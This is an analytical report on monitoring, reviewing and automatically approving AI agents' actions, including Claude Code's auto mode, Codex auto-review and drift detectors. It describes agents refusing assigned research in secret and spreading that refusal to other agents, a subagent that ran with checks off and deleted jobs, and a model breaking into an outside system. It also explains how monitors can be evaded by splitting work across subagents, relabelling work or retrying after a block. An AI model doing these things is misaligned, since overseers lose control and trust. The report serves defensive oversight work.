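When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, sending all 125 actions for review lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 80 highest-scoring actions (64%) lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though some dangerous actions then skip review. Reading the lowest-scoring actions catches few dangerous ones and leaves the reviewer less alert for the rest.

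The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from it. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and the earlier fatigue study it builds on, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), also relied on simulated human performance. The percentages therefore don't show how many cases a real reviewer can handle. The study does show that a company can't assume a lower threshold is safer, and that it would need to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift.

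### Putting a price on harm

One objection to the cost-based threshold is that harm from agents is too varied to price. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Restoring a deleted branch may take an hour if a colleague has a copy. An exposed token does little harm unless someone misuses it, and then the harm could be great. Some of the harm may fall on customers, and a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

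The usual reply is that any threshold implies a value for harm, even if nobody has written it down. Vickers and colleagues explain that a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A company can calculate the value its own threshold implies by rearranging the formula to H = c / (p × r). If it flags cases with at least a 2% chance of harm, and each review costs $5 and prevents the harm half the time, it is acting as though a typical harm costs $500. If managers think that figure is far too low, they have a reason to lower the threshold.

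The reply is right that the company can't avoid the choice, but that doesn't make the harm easier to estimate. The implied price may also reflect only how many reviewers the company hired. The choice can matter a lot. Turan assumed that missing an action that should be blocked was 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, before allowing for fatigue, the policy with the lowest total loss was to send almost everything for review. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change this result.

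Rough dollar estimates for a few classes of harm may be enough. With the same $5 reviews and an r of 0.5, a $500 harm gives a threshold of 2% and a $50,000 harm gives 0.02%, so the two thresholds stay far apart even if an estimate is wrong by a factor of three. Anthropic has graded harm on a non-monetary scale, from 0 for overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Such a scale can rank cases by severity, but its scores can't go straight into the formula because they don't show how many times worse a 10 is than a 7.

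The objection is strongest for harm that is very rare and very large. A $5 million harm would give a threshold of two in a million, and no company could review enough cases to check whether its monitor's probabilities were accurate at that level. A company would do better to list the kinds of action that always wait for a person, whatever their score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* takes this approach, with automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible or high-impact ones.

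## What counts as a case when an agent acts continuously?

A brokerage supervisor seldom has to decide where one case ends and the next begins, because the software totals trades by account. An agent acts continuously, so someone has to decide how much of its activity the monitor scores at once and how much the reviewer reads. This is difficult because often no single action is harmful by itself.

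The online shop's agents could cause such harm in several ways. The customer-list leak described earlier is a combination of actions. An agent clearing out old test data might drift, widening its search slightly at each step until it is working in folders nobody mentioned. An agent could also cause harm by issuing a routine $20 refund 300 times. An agent that skips the security tests it was asked to run causes harm by omission, which leaves no action to flag.

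### Four units of review

The unit of review is the stretch of activity that a monitor scores as one case. The table compares four units for an invented account that runs ten sessions a week, each with 500 actions. The last column is calculated at ten seconds per action and covers only the unit itself.

| Unit | What it can catch | What it misses | Earliest flag | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
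| Single action | A plainly dangerous command | Anything that depends on other actions | Before the action runs | 10 seconds |
| Window of six actions | Combinations and repetitions close together | Links between distant steps | Within a few actions | 1 minute |
| Whole trajectory | Distant combinations, drift, some omissions | Patterns across sessions | When the session ends | 83 minutes |
| One account over four weeks | Repeated attempts, stolen login details | Activity spread over many accounts | Days or weeks later | 56 hours |

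Larger units give the monitor more evidence but delay the flag, while flagging early can block legitimate work. *StepSafe* (2026), a study of when a monitor should step in, gives the example of an agent that handles personal data in its first two steps to prepare a report it has authority to produce. Only the later steps show whether the data is going where it should.

An organisation can use several units at once. Partnership on AI recommends layering checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches every kind of failure. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends step-level measures for rules that must hold at every step, such as never leaking secrets, and for finding which tools cause violations. It also recommends counting the sessions that contain any violation, since a long-running agent can look safe on average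 and still produce a rare, catastrophic chain of actions.

### How false flags add up

A low false-positive rate per action can still mean that most long sessions contain a false flag. If a monitor wrongly flags a share p of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n harmless actions is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Anthropic reported a 0.4% false-flag rate for its check on Claude Code's actions. At that rate, a request with eight actions has about a 3% chance of at least one false flag. A session of 500 actions has about an 86% chance, and averages two false flags. To lower the chance for the longer session to 5%, Anthropic would need a rate of about 0.01% per action, one fortieth of the original.

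An error rate therefore means little without its unit. Suppose the company's million daily actions come from 2,000 sessions of 500 actions each. Checking every action would produce about 4,000 false flags a day, spread across about 1,730 sessions, and reviewing them would take 333 hours. A monitor that judged whole sessions could wrongly flag 12% of them, or 240 a day, and require the same 333 hours of review, even if reviewers read each flagged session in full. Grouping the flags from one session into a single case would also save time, because the reviewer would need to learn the background only once.

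Independence is a doubtful assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the consequences of each decision an agent makes carry forward, so the agent's errors within a session depend on one another. A monitor's errors probably cluster too. A monitor that mistakes a scratch database for a live one is likely to flag every command that touches it. If false flags came in bursts of four, the average session would still contain two false flags, but only about 39% of sessions would contain any.

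Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to catch real harm. At a false-negative rate of 17%, an agent that needed three harmful actions would get all three past the monitor only 0.5% of the time, if the misses were independent. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises a similar argument from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, partly because the dangerous kind of misbehaviour might look no different from kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. The argument is also weaker if misses cluster. A monitor that fails to recognise the agent's method may miss all three actions, and the chance of all three getting through would then be much closer to 17%.

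### Adding up small suspicions

Slow drift was a problem in factories long before it was one in software. A worn machine can make parts that are all slightly too wide but still pass inspection individually. The standard remedy became the cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The inspector keeps a running total of how far the measurements exceed an allowance, instead of judging each measurement alone.

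**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with a flag when S(t) > h**

Here x(t) is the score of the latest action, k is the allowance subtracted from every score, and h is the limit for the total S, which starts at zero. S rises when a score is above k and falls when it is below k. S can't drop below zero, so a long run of low scores doesn't offset high scores later.

Suppose a monitor flags single actions that score 70 or more, and an agent starts taking actions that each score 40. The monitor won't flag any of them, however many there are. With k = 30 and h = 100, each action adds 40 − 30 = 10 to the running total. After ten actions the total is exactly 100, which doesn't exceed h, so the flag comes at the eleventh action, when the total reaches 110. Actions scoring 60 would trigger the flag at the fourth action, and actions scoring 35 at the twenty-first.

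The allowance k is usually set halfway between the normal average and the level of drift worth catching, so an allowance of 30 suits an agent that normally scores about 20. The limit h determines how long the organisation waits for evidence before flagging. Doubling it to 200 would reduce false flags but delay the flag in the example to the twenty-first action. The organisation can choose h by replaying past sessions that it believes were harmless and counting how many each setting would have flagged.

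The cumulative sum can't replace the single-action threshold. One action with a score of 100 adds only 70 to the total, so a disastrous deletion could pass unflagged. The sum also misses a combination of actions that are far apart. If opening the customer list scores 60, the total rises to 30, and three routine actions scoring 20 each bring it back to zero. When the agent sends the list out many steps later, that action also scores 60, and the total is again only 30. A limit on the number of blocked actions in a session is a cruder form of the method, but its count doesn't fall during the session.

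### Why a language model's scores may not add up

Page's method works best when normal scores vary around a steady level, each score provides new evidence, and a one-point difference means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Width measurements in millimetres come close to meeting these conditions, but risk scores from a language model may not.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can spot trouble in a planned series of steps, used a monitor that gave suspicion scores from 0 to 100. Its instructions defined 50 as having no idea whether anything was wrong. If the monitor gave a score of 50 to each of a run of harmless actions it didn't understand, each action would add 20 points and the sixth would raise a flag. That flag might be worth reviewing, but it would reflect the monitor's confusion rather than drift.

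The same instructions called for scores across the full range, not just multiples of 5 or 10. Rounding to the nearest ten would turn a steady run of 34s into 30s, and the total would never rise above zero. The unrounded scores would have raised a flag at the twenty-sixth action.

Many monitors also read earlier actions before they score the latest one. One suspicious command can then raise the next ten scores as well as its own, so the cumulative sum counts the same evidence eleven times. A company that wants to add up scores could have the monitor score only the evidence each new action adds, though it may be hard for a model to separate this from the earlier evidence.

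Normal scores also differ between tasks. An agent that maintains databases might score 35 on ordinary work and so raise a flag at its twenty-first action in every session, while an agent that edits web pages could drift far above its usual score of 5 before the total rose at all. Separate allowances for each type of task would help, but the company would need enough past sessions of each type to set them, and would have to set them again whenever it changed the monitor's model. Even with a well-fitted allowance, an agent whose actions all score just below k never raises a flag.

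### What tests of trajectory monitors have found

Another approach is to give a language model more of the trajectory and let it judge the pattern directly. *StepShield* (2026) tested how much history such a judge needs to catch an agent that goes rogue. The main measure was an early-intervention rate, which is higher when the judge catches the agent soon after it goes rogue.

| What the judge received | Early-intervention rate | Share of rogue cases caught |
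|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Plus three earlier steps | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Plus five earlier steps | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Plus all earlier steps | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The judge worked best when it saw five earlier steps, though the differences between window sizes were small. Giving it the full history slowed it from 510 to 850 milliseconds. None of the trajectories in the length comparison had more than 20 steps, so the best window for a session of 500 actions could be quite different.

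Longer trajectories made the task harder. The judge's early-intervention rate fell from 0.71 on trajectories of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on those of 15 to 20 steps. The rate for StaticGuard, a simpler detector, fell from 0.34 to 0.18.

An average can hide large differences between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. A company that buys a monitor based on short-session tests therefore needs to repeat the tests at the lengths its own agents reach.

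A monitor can also read less. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the errors that made an agent fail, gives its detector the current step and the task instruction in full, medium-length summaries of the previous two steps, and brief notes on everything earlier. The notes keep the names of important items and the agent's unfulfilled commitments. This could help with combinations of steps that are far apart, as long as the summariser doesn't leave out a relevant detail as unimportant, such as the agent opening the customer list at step 3.

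Summarising activity in layers also improved detection in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), more so for the newer model. All four monitors in that study caught common malicious prompts more often than harmful tasks carried out on a computer. They did somewhat worse when they had only low-level actions without the reasoning. Copying an image, for example, looks the same whether it is part of a backup or a theft.

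Some of the weakness comes from using monitors built for something else. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, studied open-source guard models, which developers mostly build to moderate text. When two cases differed only in the formal description of the tool the agent called, the models did no better than chance at telling them apart. The models' internal activity did distinguish the cases, however, and a small classifier trained on that activity performed about as well as a fully retrained guard model, with about a sixth of the training time. The method requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents its monitor through a standard API probably can't use it.

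When a flag covers a whole trajectory, the reviewer still has to find the step that caused it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of trajectories, their accuracy at finding the first error fell more than their accuracy at judging steps in general. The models missed small factual errors and policy breaches in long texts, and sometimes marked correct steps as wrong based on rules they had made up. *FALAT* (2026), a tool that traces failures back through steps that depend on each other, identified the exact step in 46% of automatically generated trajectories and 29% of harder, hand-crafted ones. A tool with that accuracy can suggest where to start reading, but a reviewer who checks only the step it identifies will usually be checking the wrong one.

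### When subagents share the work

An agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, each of which works from its own instructions and produces its own trajectory. The actions that together cause harm can then be split across trajectories. In the shop, one subagent might export the customer list to a file called "report", and another might follow an instruction to send "report" to a supplier. Each action is ordinary on its own, so a reviewer would need both records, along with the main agent's instructions, to see that the shop had given away its customers' details.

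Splitting the work also defeats a cumulative sum that restarts with each subagent. If 50 subagents each take ten actions that score 40, every total stops at exactly 100 and none raises a flag, even though the task contains 500 suspicious actions. The company can avoid this by keeping one total per task, which requires labeling every subagent's log with the task's identifier.

Identifying the responsible agent is easier than finding the exact step, but still unreliable. *FALAT* correctly identified the agent in 68% of the automatically generated cases and 73% of the hand-crafted ones.

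None of this helps if the subagents leave no record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee set to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents that ran unmonitored and with permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many jobs, and people learned of the subagents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

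### Misuse spread across many requests

Some misuse cannot be detected from a single trajectory, even a complete one. *The Oversight Gap* included a condition designed so that a single transcript contained nothing to distinguish harmful conduct from harmless, which meant that even a better monitor could not have done so from one transcript. The monitors scored about 50%, the same as guessing, whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64. When they received a pair of transcripts and a rule, their accuracy rose to about 86% on sessions of 16 turns.

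Anthropic used a similar argument to justify keeping customers' records. From June 9, 2026, it required prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. It adds that espionage and data-extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests.

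According to ai.rud.is, the August Risk Report adds the case of an attacker with a stolen account or access key who uses Claude against the customer's own systems and staff. Anthropic reports that it has seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. Each request comes from a valid account, so a monitor that reads requests one at a time has no earlier behaviour to compare them with.

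Many customers objected, particularly in regulated industries. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the policy led companies including Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. Anthropic changed the policy on September 2, less than three months after it took effect.

Its replacement still covers a longer period, but customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems there analyse a rolling window of activity across sessions and accounts. Flags go to the customer's own reviewers, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, and let eligible customers go without retention until then.

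OpenAI had announced a comparable system two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop as one of the risks that can develop over a long task. The agent's next command may be ordinary, and it is a violation only because it follows the stop instruction. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and investigates it.

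Both companies sell the models concerned, and neither announcement gives a count of the attacks that the wider view caught. Their reasoning is still sound, because a pattern across requests can't be found after the earlier requests have been deleted. How long to keep them is less clear. In January 2026, a Claude model broke into an outside system during a security test, but Anthropic didn't identify the incident until August. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had left out the set that contained it. The transcripts in that set were records of Anthropic's own tests, and the company still had them. Under a 30-day limit, the evidence would have been deleted by the spring.

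Customers' reviewers, unlike Anthropic's, can ask a colleague whether an unusual job was authorised, but they see only their own organisation's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once to collect Claude's outputs for training rival models, and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Even a month of one account's activity might have looked normal. Someone who could see across accounts would have to link them before treating the whole network as one case.

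### The refusal nobody noticed for three days

Omissions are harder still, because a monitor scores what an agent does. The August Risk Report describes an experiment, detailed in the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), in which several Claude agents looked for training data that seemed harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring system. Researchers seldom dealt with the agents directly and followed progress mainly through the scores, datasets and summaries.

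One agent became concerned that it was finding ways around safety monitoring. It recognised the work as legitimate research, but decided to only refine existing techniques and stop looking for new ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same. The automatic scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone thought progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found that several agents were refusing to look for new techniques.

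No threshold on single actions would have caught this. Refining an existing technique was part of the job, so each action deserved a low score, and the searches the agents didn't run left nothing to score. A running total of risk scores would have stayed near zero. A monitor that read the whole trajectory might have caught it, but only by comparing the agents' work with their instructions or by recognising the notebook entry as a refusal.

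thezvi thinks Claude had some reason to hesitate, since the task was to invent ways of corrupting models, and regards the episode as a failure of process more than of the model's values. On this view, Claude should be free to refuse but should do so openly. That would also make the monitoring easier, because an open refusal is an event that software can send to a person.

Page's method can catch some omissions if it counts the work that should be happening and looks for a fall. The sign is reversed, so that the total grows when the count x(t) is below the allowance:

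**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + k − x(t))**

Suppose the agents normally record six new techniques a day, and the researchers set k = 3 and h = 5. When the agents stop searching, the total rises to 3 on the first day and 6 on the second, raising a flag a day before anyone opened the notebook in the real case. But the researchers would have had to know beforehand to count new techniques. They would also have had to check that the entries were really new, because an agent trying to hide its refusal could relabel old techniques and keep the count at six.

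## How are agents' actions checked before they run?

The simplest way to check an agent's action is to ask the user with a permission prompt, which shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code used to prompt by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction that can, for example, run a program or delete a folder), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

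Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. The comparison is imprecise, because users may reject a safe plan that they think is a bad idea.

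Users who wanted fewer interruptions could run the agent in a sandbox or turn off the approval prompts. A sandbox confines the agent's commands to certain files and can block internet access, but someone has to adjust it whenever the agent needs something new. Turning off the prompts also removed their protection. In March 2026, Anthropic added a third option called auto mode, in which a classifier, a second language model, decides whether an action may run instead of the user.

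### Where the defaults stand

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview that customers on the Team plan had to switch on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, it has been the default on every plan, including for customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. That change was in force by November 12, when Soldani (2026) checked version 2.1.322 for *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

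Auto mode is the default for sessions that a person runs in a terminal or VS Code. Sessions still start with manual prompts in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and on models too old to support auto mode. Users who had already chosen another mode can keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Scripted runs also start in manual mode. Since nobody may be there to answer a prompt, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged approval in advance or selected auto mode.

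As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still recommends that most Codex users start with the mode in which the agent asks before going beyond its workspace. OpenAI also offers automatic review, but users of the desktop app have to enable it in the settings and then select it.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes each action through a fixed order of steps, and the first step that applies settles the matter.

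1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Actions on a built-in allowlist, such as opening a file or searching the code, run without a check because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, since developers can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. A few sensitive files are exceptions, including Claude Code's own settings.
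3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, which is mostly shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

In the online shop's refund task, two of the nine actions only read files and one edits the project's code, so these three run unchecked. The classifier checks the three test runs, the deletion, the creation of the new database and the upload. If the developer has a rule that allows the test command, the test runs skip the classifier too.

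The classifier works from written rules. The first version had more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, disabling security logs and skipping reviews. The classifier compares the action with these rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier also has to assess what a command does, not just how it looks, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier checks the script's contents.

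The classifier would probably block the deletion in the refund task, because one of the current rules covers irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and the developer asked only for a fix to the refund test. It would apply that rule whether the folder held real or made-up orders. The shop's orders would be safe, but on most days the block would be a false alarm, and the agent would have to set up its test database in a new folder.

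Another check scans the material the agent reads for prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text. The classifier also checks work that an agent hands to a subagent. It reviews the instructions before the subagent starts, because the subagent's own checks would treat them as coming from the user. It reviews the subagent's whole record at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this last review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning added.

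### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results that its tools return.

It removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and a classifier given this explanation might allow the deletion. It also removes the results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a web page contains instructions to send the company's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow them, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it does receive the attempt to send the passwords, which is reason enough to block the action.

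Anthropic also tested the alternatives on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. The classifier did worse when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't verify what the agent has learned during the task. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In the refund task, the classifier wouldn't see the test error that led the agent to the old database. It would also miss a bad purpose that showed only in the agent's reasoning, so Anthropic treats monitoring of that reasoning as a complement to auto mode.

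Anthropic has since given the classifier a little more information. It now receives the project's standing instructions, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code passes along whether the project contains any.

### The tests from March 2026

The classifier works in the two stages described earlier. The fast filter outputs only yes or no, and the slower check uses step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together.

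| Test set | What the test measured | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage roughly triples the number of missed leaks. The two stages together missed 57 of the 1,000 synthetic leaks, compared with 18 for the filter alone.

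The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use but the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's stored history. The request was related to that action but didn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission to do it again.

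Consent is harder to judge than danger because people phrase requests imprecisely. The classifier can recognise a force-push from the command, but it has to infer from the conversation whether the user wanted one. A human assistant who was unsure would ask. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current rules, a user who writes "you can force-push" has not lifted the block, according to Anthropic, because the message must also name the branch, the line of work that the agent would overwrite. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. A user can also forbid things in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to upload anything before a review. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the prohibition may be lost if Claude Code drops the message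 when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any prohibition that has to hold.

### When a person steps in

When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. It also notifies the user, who can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. Most blocks don't interrupt anyone, and a false block therefore usually requires only one retry.

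After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Once the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

The limit of three doesn't guarantee that a person steps in before a persistent agent does harm. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance (0.83³) of blocking the first three attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 43%, though it would be lower if misses clustered.

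Unattended runs have no user to prompt. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when the run reached a limit. It now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working. A few false alarms no longer cost a company a night's work, but an agent looking for a way past the classifier can keep trying. If the classifier's misses were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

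Claude Code has a separate check for the most destructive deletions, such as a command that would erase the user's home folder. In a terminal, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and blocks the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately blocks any further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

If the check fails because Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. When the check fails in the coding agent made by Snowflake, a data company, the agent shows the user an ordinary approval prompt, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*. Both designs avoid running an unchecked action, but Snowflake's needs a user present to answer the prompt.

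Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published. Some customers in that account still want to make certain decisions themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

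### Evidence since March

Anthropic supported the August change of default with several further tests. In one of them, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code and systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Apollo had shared. The 7% applies to attacks designed to defeat the classifier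 and doesn't replace the 17% measured on agents' real mistakes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

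These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the pipeline flagged all 24. If it flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users could also choose their mode, and those who kept manual prompts may have been doing riskier work. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, which makes it less likely to be due to chance but doesn't address either problem. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it didn't report the number of sessions.

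In a third test, Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts at prompt injection, which means hijacking agents through material they read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That mostly reflects the models' own resistance, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks off. An automatic reviewer had a clearer effect on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where it cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

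### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

Codex relies first on a sandbox. By default, its commands can change files in the project folder and read most files on the computer, but can't use the network, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. An agent that needs more access, for instance to download a software package, has to request approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent can answer these requests in place of the user.

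*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

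The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It reads the results of tool calls and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore read the error that led an agent to delete a database, or check what the folder contains. The extra information also gives an agent or an attacker more ways to influence the reviewer, and OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead it into approving commands. Anthropic's classifier did worse with extra information, but a different model with different instructions may not.

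In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks. Its 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's figure came from real sessions.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can still refuse.

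The sandbox determines which actions reach the reviewer. If the folder in the refund task is inside the project, Codex can delete it without review, even if it holds real orders. If the command has to reach a database on another machine, it needs network access, so the request goes to the reviewer. Claude Code's classifier would normally judge the command in both cases. OpenAI gives another example of harm within the sandbox, in which an agent plants malicious code in a formatting tool stored in the project, and the user's editor might later run that tool outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its intentions.

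### Judging the effect instead of the command

A command's text may not show what the command will do. Developers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but a file in each project defines what the command deletes, and that might include source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, disconnects the environment from the network and runs the command while recording what happens. It condenses the recording into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

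The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request in the obvious way causes harm. The other set has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run also secretly destroys a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version counts as a false alarm.

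| System | Harm in SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two Claude Code rows give the fairest comparison because both systems worked with the same agent and the same approving model. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures for auto mode may differ from those with Anthropic's own classifier.

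Observation helped most by reducing false alarms. Without the report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and its files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It could reliably tell dangerous tools from harmless ones only after seeing what they did.

Caper can't fully test every action in advance. It can undo a deletion inside the snapshot but not a payment or a message, so it has to block the connection and judge the attempt. In the refund task, the report would show a deleted database or an attempt to reach an outside server, and the approver would still have to work out whether the orders were real. A malicious tool might also detect the sandbox and avoid doing harm until the command runs for real. The delay is modest, at about half a second for each approved command on top of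 roughly three seconds for the decision.

Letting the agent review the effects worked less well. Another system in the study, YoloFS, showed the agent its changes after each command and let it decide whether to undo them. With hidden tools, 35.3% of tasks still ended in harm. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

### Agents that decide when to ask

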